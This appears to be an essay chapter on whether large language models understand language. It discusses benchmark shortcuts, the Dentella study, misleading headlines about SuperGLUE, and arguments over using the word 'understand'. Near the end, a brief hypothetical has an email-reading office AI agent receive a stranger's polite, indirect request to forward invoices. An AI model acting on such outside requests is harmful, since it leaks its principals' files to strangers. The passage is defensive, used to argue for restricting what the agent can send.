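Seven LLMs answered the questions six times each, and 400 native speakers answered them too. Taken together, the models did no better than guessing. ChatGPT-4 did best, with 83% correct, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%, and the other four were at or below chance. The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. People were mostly right and almost never changed their answers. The study's statistical estimates imply that a typical person had about a 96% chance of getting a typical question right, and a typical model about 44% when it could answer at any length.

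Some of the wrong answers were odd. Gemini was told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, but wrote that it couldn't tell whether John had read to Franck without more information, such as what John was reading. It added that Franck might merely have been present.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models lack "a real understanding of language". For most of the models they tested, this is hard to dispute on sentences of this kind. They suggest this is because LLMs lack an operation for combining words into larger meanings. They didn't test that, and ChatGPT-4's 83% is difficult to explain if LLMs as a class can't tell who did what.

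Their comparison of ChatGPT-4 with people is also lopsided. They point out that 51 of the 400 participants made no mistakes, while ChatGPT-4 made some, but the other 349 participants made some too. The fair comparison is with the typical person, who still scores about 13 points higher than ChatGPT-4.

Nearly all of the testing took place in December 2023, and the models are long out of date. Scores of 93 to 98% on new entailment items without giveaways make it unlikely that current LLMs would be at chance on questions about who kissed whom, but those items were different, so neither result replaces the other. The experiment shows that a system of that time could write fluent paragraphs and still misread one short sentence of common words. Fluency was therefore very poor evidence of understanding then, and it is the evidence most chatbot users have.

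### What a better test needs

Defenders of LLMs have a good reply to much of this, which is that a shortcut in a test doesn't show that a system took it. If the answers to an exam leak, a student who scores 95% may still know the subject, but the score no longer gives the examiner reason to think so. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that their own experiments don't show that the models fail to understand the sentence pairs. HANS and the kissing questions are different because the systems answered them wrongly, so a critic can cite them as evidence that the systems tested misunderstood.

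But anyone who makes this reply can no longer count MNLI scores as evidence of understanding. MNLI is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, so a high GLUE score partly reflects knowledge of how MNLI's workers wrote. Not every GLUE task is as bad. On RTE, another entailment task, RoBERTa kept only 19% of its advantage without nouns. But an average over nine tasks doesn't show which of them can still support the inference to understanding.

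Defenders also say that researchers can write better tests, and the new items show that they can. The first requirement is that the items be new to the model, so researchers must write them after its training data ends and keep them private. Once the items and answers are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, so researchers have to keep writing new ones.

Writing new items isn't enough, because the 168 new items in MNLI's style had the same giveaways as MNLI. Test makers therefore also have to remove part of each item and publish how well systems still score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend reporting a system's score from the hypothesis alone alongside any NLI score. For questions about a passage, the equivalent is the score without the passage, which would have shown that BioASQ partly tests medical knowledge.

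Each test item should also come with a paraphrase that has the same answer, a slightly changed version that has the opposite answer, and a task that requires using the same information. A model should get credit only if it gets all four right. Guessing and pattern-matching would then succeed much less often. With yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses gets one question right half the time but all four right only once in sixteen.

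People have to take the same test as the model under the same conditions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model failed because it didn't understand or because the question was confusing or the task laborious. Dentella and colleagues made this comparison well, but Mancoridis and colleagues left it out. The human scores should come from ordinary readers who haven't seen the answers. Their errors matter as much as their average score, because making the same mistakes as people is different evidence about understanding from failing a question such as whether John read to Franck.

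It also helps if, before the results come in, critics name the failure that would show misunderstanding and defenders name the score that would be too low to support their claim. This makes it harder to reinterpret a test after machines pass it, the way the designers of the Winograd schemas did.

The set of 148 items without giveaways meets several of these conditions. The items were new and private, the researchers also tested damaged versions of them, and they removed the best-known cues. But the set lacks paraphrases and a proper human baseline, and the researchers discarded every item on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended answer, which probably made the remaining items easy. A larger set without these flaws would be a much better test of whether LLMs understand short English sentences than any of the benchmarks with "language understanding" in their names.

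## How the choice of words changes a claim about a model

Several benchmarks have "language understanding" in their names, and readers may assume from the name alone that a high score means understanding. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised a similar habit among programmers in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a researcher who gives the name "UNDERSTAND" to an AI program's main loop, the instructions it repeats until it stops, is "merely begging the question", because the name assumes what the program is supposed to demonstrate. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding.

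McDermott suggested the same check for stored knowledge. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program works exactly as before, but the record "looks much more dubious", as McDermott put it in a passage quoted in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*. McShane's record of the squirrel does somewhat better on this check, because it would still link the eater to the thing eaten if every concept were renamed.

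Developers can overstate what an LLM does through the names of its tests and the verbs they use to describe it. They can't do so by calling a loop UNDERSTAND, as in McDermott's example, because training sets the model's parameters and developers don't name them one by one.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) applied McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics" to the names of benchmarks, which researchers name after "the skills we hope they test". Her examples are the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). By 2021 machines had passed the human baseline on all three, and headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading" followed. Mitchell objected that the benchmarks test only very limited versions of these abilities.

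If the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) had been called G0035, most readers of Microsoft's announcement of a score of 90.8 would have asked what the test was. Learning that it consisted of nine sets of questions about short English texts would have given them a fair idea of the achievement. Tests need memorable names, and a name can state an aim without claiming success. The name becomes misleading when someone reports it as a finding, for example by saying that a model understands language because it scored well on GLUE.

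### From a score to a headline

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE. It takes only four sentences to get from that result to a claim about understanding:

1. A combination of DeBERTa models averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE, and the human baseline was 89.8.
2. The combination beat the human baseline on a benchmark of natural language understanding tasks.
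3. Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding.
4. The model understands language better than people do.

It is fair to say that the model's scores "beat the human baseline", though this hides a margin of half a point. Microsoft went no further in its own headline. The technology site Neowin did, with *Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding*, which drops the words "benchmark" and "tasks". A researcher can still defend that headline by taking "natural language understanding" in the task sense, as the name of what SuperGLUE contains. But most readers don't know the task sense. They will take the words in their ordinary meaning and conclude that the model understands language better than people do.

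Microsoft ended its post by warning that the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU". Neowin quoted the full warning well below a headline that seems to contradict it. The headline and the warning are consistent only if "natural language understanding" means the SuperGLUE tasks in the headline and the human ability in the warning.

Microsoft's post also made the mistake easier to make. It gave a sample question about whether a child became immune to a disease by avoiding exposure to it or by receiving the vaccine. Microsoft wrote that the model "needs to understand the causal relationship" to answer correctly. But a system that had learned only that "immune" and "vaccine" often occur together would also choose the vaccine. Microsoft was assuming, as the designers of the Winograd schemas had, that a machine must do the task the way a person does.

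In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The article made a weaker claim, that AI systems "very nearly match or exceed" people in tasks including reading comprehension. The evidence was scores on benchmarks with names such as "Reading Comprehension". Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from surpassing them at that ability.

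Researchers can answer that such phrases are shorthand that their colleagues understand, a reply Mitchell considers in her 2021 paper. When an IBM executive claimed that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, IBM's scientists knew that Watson didn't read as people do. Mitchell worries that the public doesn't know this, and that the shorthand also influences how experts think about their own systems. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, she made the same point about programs that extract information from texts. People call this "reading", and then find it natural to believe that it closely resembles human reading.

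### Avoiding the word

One remedy is to stop saying that LLMs understand, at least to readers who might take it literally. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, attribute a view of this kind to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. On his view, someone who types "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text, and "Amsterdam" is a good answer to that question. A writer who agrees would report that the model completed the sentence correctly, without adding that it understood the question.

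The case for this caution is that when a person answers a question, we assume much more about them than that they know the answer. If you ask a colleague a question and she says "Amsterdam", you expect her to know that you wanted the information, and to correct herself if she later learns she was wrong. Someone who reads that a chatbot "understood the question" may expect the same from the chatbot.

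In *Going Whole Hog*, a philosophical defence of AI minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) attack arguments that start from how LLMs work. They point out that people often go from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text" without justifying the "just". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that it is just dyed linen and cotton and therefore worthless. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that a model understands because it predicts words. It doesn't count against the more modest advice to describe what the model did when a word like "understand" might mislead.

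Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann (2024) give a different reason for caution in *Large Models of What?* They argue that if people keep applying "language" and "understanding" literally to machines, the words will gradually come to mean whatever the machines do. They think this would lose what matters most in human conversation. On their view, understanding language means working out meanings with other people, which requires a body, a shared activity, and something at stake for the speaker.

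Birhane and McGann's best example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use online to get past automatic moderation. Users who want to talk about death write "unalive", and sex workers call themselves "accountants". The substitutes work because the people using them very much want to keep talking and share enough experience to guess what a new word means. Birhane and McGann argue that an LLM can adopt such a word if a user supplies it, but has no reason of its own to invent one.

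They compare LLMs with aircraft, noting that an Airbus tells us little about how hummingbirds fly. But we say that both fly, and mean it literally. Using "fly" for machines didn't make the word meaningless or persuade anyone that aircraft flap their wings, so a word can be extended to machines without harm. However, anyone can see how an Airbus flies, while a chatbot's user sees only fluent text, the kind of evidence that proved misleading in the 2023 tests. "Understands" therefore needs more explanation than "flies", but this doesn't show that the claim is false.

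Some of their evidence is also weaker now. They cite a finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds, and suggest that LLMs hardly ever do. But when Saba asked an LLM about the loud omelet, it asked for more context. Their claim that nothing is at stake for the machine remains, and no test of comprehension can settle it.

### Keeping the word because it works

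Van Dijk and colleagues defend everyday talk about what LLMs understand, on practical grounds. If you see someone running towards a bus stop, you assume they want to catch the bus and can predict that they will wave at the driver, without knowing anything about their brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that we likewise credit other people with understanding because it helps us make sense of their behaviour and deal with them.

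The same approach works for a chatbot. Someone who thinks "it has confused the two Johns" knows what to type next. It is also true that the system computes a probability for each word piece, but that is useless to the person typing, because nobody can do the calculation in their head. The approach doesn't suit every machine. Van Dijk and colleagues note that engineers who want to land a rover on Mars do better using physics than asking what the rover wants.

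If the word "understanding" is justified by the predictions it supports, those predictions have to be right most of the time, and some fail badly. A user who assumes that a chatbot understands a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash will predict that it knows the car has to be there, but in 2026 many models recommended walking. A person who can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme can usually complete a poem in it, but GPT-4o could explain the scheme and failed to complete the poem. A writer who keeps the word because of its predictions should be able to say which requests it works well for and which it doesn't.

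Van Dijk and colleagues don't claim that people should think of LLMs in this way, and they expect scientists to be more reluctant to do so. A scientific description also has to fit other accepted theories, and neuroscientists who study mental states link them to activity in brains, which LLMs resemble only loosely. Van Dijk and colleagues also hold that real understanding can never be observed from outside, in people or machines. That claim is too strong if understanding involves internal representations, since researchers found Othello-GPT's representation of the board by looking inside the network.

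### Taking the word literally

Cappelen and Dever think the sentence "ChatGPT understands questions" is literally true. They also think ChatGPT has beliefs and goals of its own.

Loose talk is saying something that is strictly false but close enough, such as saying that Maria arrived at three when she arrived at two minutes past. Cappelen and Dever compare talk about ChatGPT with loose talk in several ways.

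They look at whether speakers retract a claim when someone challenges it. If you point out that it was 3:02, Maria's friend will concede at once, because the exact minute never mattered. Suppose a user says that ChatGPT understood a question, and someone objects that it didn't really. If the user had been speaking loosely, they should concede just as easily, but many users would instead point to ChatGPT's answer.

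They also consider slack regulators, expressions such as "exactly" and "loosely speaking" that indicate how strictly to take a sentence. "Loosely speaking, Maria arrived at three" sounds natural, but "Loosely speaking, ChatGPT understood my question" sounds odd. A listener would probably take the second sentence to mean that ChatGPT missed part of the question, as they would if it were about a person.

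Conjunctions also test the loose-talk view. "My sister and ChatGPT both understood the question" sounds normal, but on this view the speaker would have to be using "understood" strictly for the sister and loosely for ChatGPT. Loose talk also usually involves a scale, such as minutes from three o'clock, and a precise version the speaker could have used, such as "3:02". Neither is easy to find for "ChatGPT understands", and Cappelen and Dever count this against the loose-talk view.

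These tests depend on what speakers would say, and speakers differ. A philosopher who accepts Searle's argument may use "understand" in conversation and take it back if questioned. The lack of a precise version may also mean only that chatbots are new and people haven't settled on one yet.

A bigger problem is that the tests show what people mean, and people can mean something literally and be wrong. For centuries people said that the sun goes round the earth, and meant it literally. If users mean literally that ChatGPT understands them, then they believe it does. Judging whether they are right requires the kinds of evidence in the earlier chapters.

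Cappelen and Dever use ordinary observations as data, as well as facts about how people talk. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands us when we ask it for the capital of France. But a sceptic watching the same exchange would say only that ChatGPT gave the right answer, so saying that it understood us assumes the point in dispute.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against what they call the performance–existence fallacy, the belief that poor performance is evidence that an ability is missing. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk away in the middle of a conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. This example shows that mistakes don't prove an ability is missing, but they could still be evidence that it is. Because Cappelen and Dever start from ChatGPT's right answers, they can't ignore its wrong ones. We also have other evidence that children have minds,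 since they have human brains and grow into adults who can explain themselves.

### Adding a qualifier

Some writers qualify "understanding" with an adjective. Lin distinguishes "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. On this usage, current LLMs have substantial functional understanding in limited areas and none of the human kind. This lets a writer credit models with answering questions about a contract without suggesting that they know from experience what signing one involves.

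The qualifier "functional" isn't neutral, however. On the ability account, understanding is the appropriate use of information across tasks, so "functional" adds nothing and wrongly suggests that something is missing. On the consciousness account, functional understanding isn't a kind of understanding, just as a toy duck isn't a kind of duck. The phrase suits people who think there are two kinds of understanding, which is the point under dispute.

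"Functional understanding" is also imprecise in practice, because "across tasks" doesn't specify which tasks a model performs or how reliably. Two writers can both credit a model with functional understanding and expect different things of it. Neowin cut "benchmark" and "tasks" from a much plainer description, and an editor short of space would probably cut "functional" too. Lin's advice to ask which concrete tasks a system performs reliably is more useful than the phrase.

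### What readers take from the words

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that words like "understands" change what readers believe. There is some evidence for this, but less than either side's confidence suggests. Lin cites research showing that human-like language about AI has become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage amplifies it. Lin also cites nationally representative surveys in which the metaphors people use for AI were linked to their trust in it and their willingness to adopt it. But people who already trust AI may choose warmer metaphors, so this link can't show that the metaphors create the trust.

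Experiments are better suited to that question. In the user studies that Lin cites, human-like cues in a system's interface changed how accurate and how risky people thought it was. But a chatbot that calls itself "I" or answers in a human voice differs from a journalist who writes that a model "understands". Inie and colleagues (2024) came closer to the journalist's case by having people read descriptions of invented products, written with or without human-like language. They found no overall difference in trust, although the effect varied with the product and the kind of language. That result is evidence against the idea that one verb reliably makes people trust a system. The study didn't test Mitchell's worry that headlines about models beating humans lead people to overestimate what the models can do.

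Shomir Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, explains how the misunderstanding can arise in an interview. Researchers have used words such as "predict", "read" and "learn" for decades without meaning that a program thinks. Someone outside the field may reasonably assume that predicting something requires understanding it, and so take "the model predicts the next word" as a claim about thinking. "Hallucinate" causes a similar problem. A person who is hallucinating is thinking, however strangely, but researchers don't agree that an LLM said to be hallucinating is thinking.

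Wilson recommends that researchers explain what such a word means in context, replace it with a plainer one if possible, and describe the benchmark behind a claim. Wilson bases this advice on published examples and dealings with journalists, and did not measure whether it changes the resulting coverage. Because people talk about lamps and umbrellas as if they had minds, Wilson also suggests acknowledging that the metaphor is natural and then explaining where it stops being accurate.

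### The harm in claiming too little

Samuel Bowman, who helped to create GLUE and SuperGLUE, argued in 2022 that researchers also mislead people by understating what language models can do, which he called underclaiming. Researchers often do this with the good intention of countering hype. Bowman worried that experts who deny abilities that systems plainly have will lose credibility when they warn about real harms, and that society will have less time to prepare for stronger systems. Van Dijk and colleagues share his concern and add that underclaiming could discourage researchers from studying how LLMs work and encourage simplistic views of what the models are for.

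A writer can underclaim even with accurate numbers. Earlier models did poorly on the questions about who kissed whom, but anyone who cites those results as a fact about chatbots in 2026 is describing systems that most people no longer use.

Another way to underclaim is to describe only the language model when people are using a larger system built around it. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who knew only that an LLM predicts text would have greatly underestimated what GeneGPT could do.

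Blanket denials also appear in official rules. Lin quotes policies from the academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that describe LLMs as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The policies sensibly aim to keep authors responsible for their work. But authors need to check their references whether or not LLMs can be creative, and if a model later does something that looks creative, the policies lose their stated justification.

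The most serious consequence concerns safety. Lin argues that treating LLMs as mere parrots understates the risks that come from their unreliability, scale and misuse. Suppose an office lets an AI agent read incoming email and send files. A manager who believes the agent is "just autocomplete" may see no danger in a stranger's polite, indirect request to forward last month's invoices. A manager who assumes the agent can work out what the stranger wants will restrict what it can send, without having to decide whether it really understands.

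Overclaiming would also mislead the office. If the manager believes the agent understands email as an employee does, they may expect it to notice that the request is suspicious. The word "understands" suggests both the ability to follow an instruction and the separate ability to judge whether to follow it.

### Three claims, rewritten

A writer can avoid many of these problems by giving readers the information that "understands" leaves out: what the task was, who the comparison group was, under what conditions the test took place, and where the system failed. Take Neowin's headline, "Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding". A more informative version would be:

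In January 2021, a combination of Microsoft's DeBERTa models trained on labelled examples averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English reading tasks. The human baseline, drawn from several studies with different procedures, was 89.8. People still did better on five of the eight.

A reader could infer from the headline that the model would follow a conversation better than a person, or that a company could let it read customers' complaints unsupervised. The longer version supports neither conclusion. It does support the conclusion that a system trained for these tasks could match people's average on them, which was a real achievement. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* quoted Bowman, who was almost as careful. He called SuperGLUE's datasets some of the hardest of their type that had been freely available two years earlier.

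The next claim is an invented one, though people often say similar things: "GPT-4 understands medical cases better than doctors do." Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 that someone might cite in support of it. An accurate summary would be:

In a 2024 trial that used written case descriptions, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who used conventional resources. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those who couldn't, a difference that may be due to chance.

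After reading the short claim, a patient might describe their symptoms to a chatbot instead of a doctor. But the trial used written cases in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. It did not test whether GPT-4 would ask about recent travel, or recognise that an answer about a visitor with a fever mattered. The short claim also leaves out a surprising result included in the longer version, that giving doctors the better-scoring system barely helped them. In a later trial with the same cases, doctors and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two trials would be more useful to a hospital than any claim about what GPT-4 understands.

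Denials need the same treatment. "Language models don't understand what people mean" sounds cautious, but it covers every model and every kind of remark. Li and colleagues' questions about everyday choices support something narrower:

In 2026 researchers gave ten language models pairs of everyday questions in which an unstated condition could decide the answer, for example that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Nine models were worse than human raters at telling when the condition applied, and the best did about as well as the raters. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, giving answers consistent with the condition in 73% of those cases.

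Someone who reads this version will check a model's advice about errands, and may choose the model that did best. The leading models usually filled the gaps in incomplete instructions as the speaker intended, but a reader of the blanket denial might also conclude that a model can't act on a request that leaves things out. The gap-filling result is more important for the manager of the office with the email agent, because the agent can act on a stranger's message that doesn't spell out the request.
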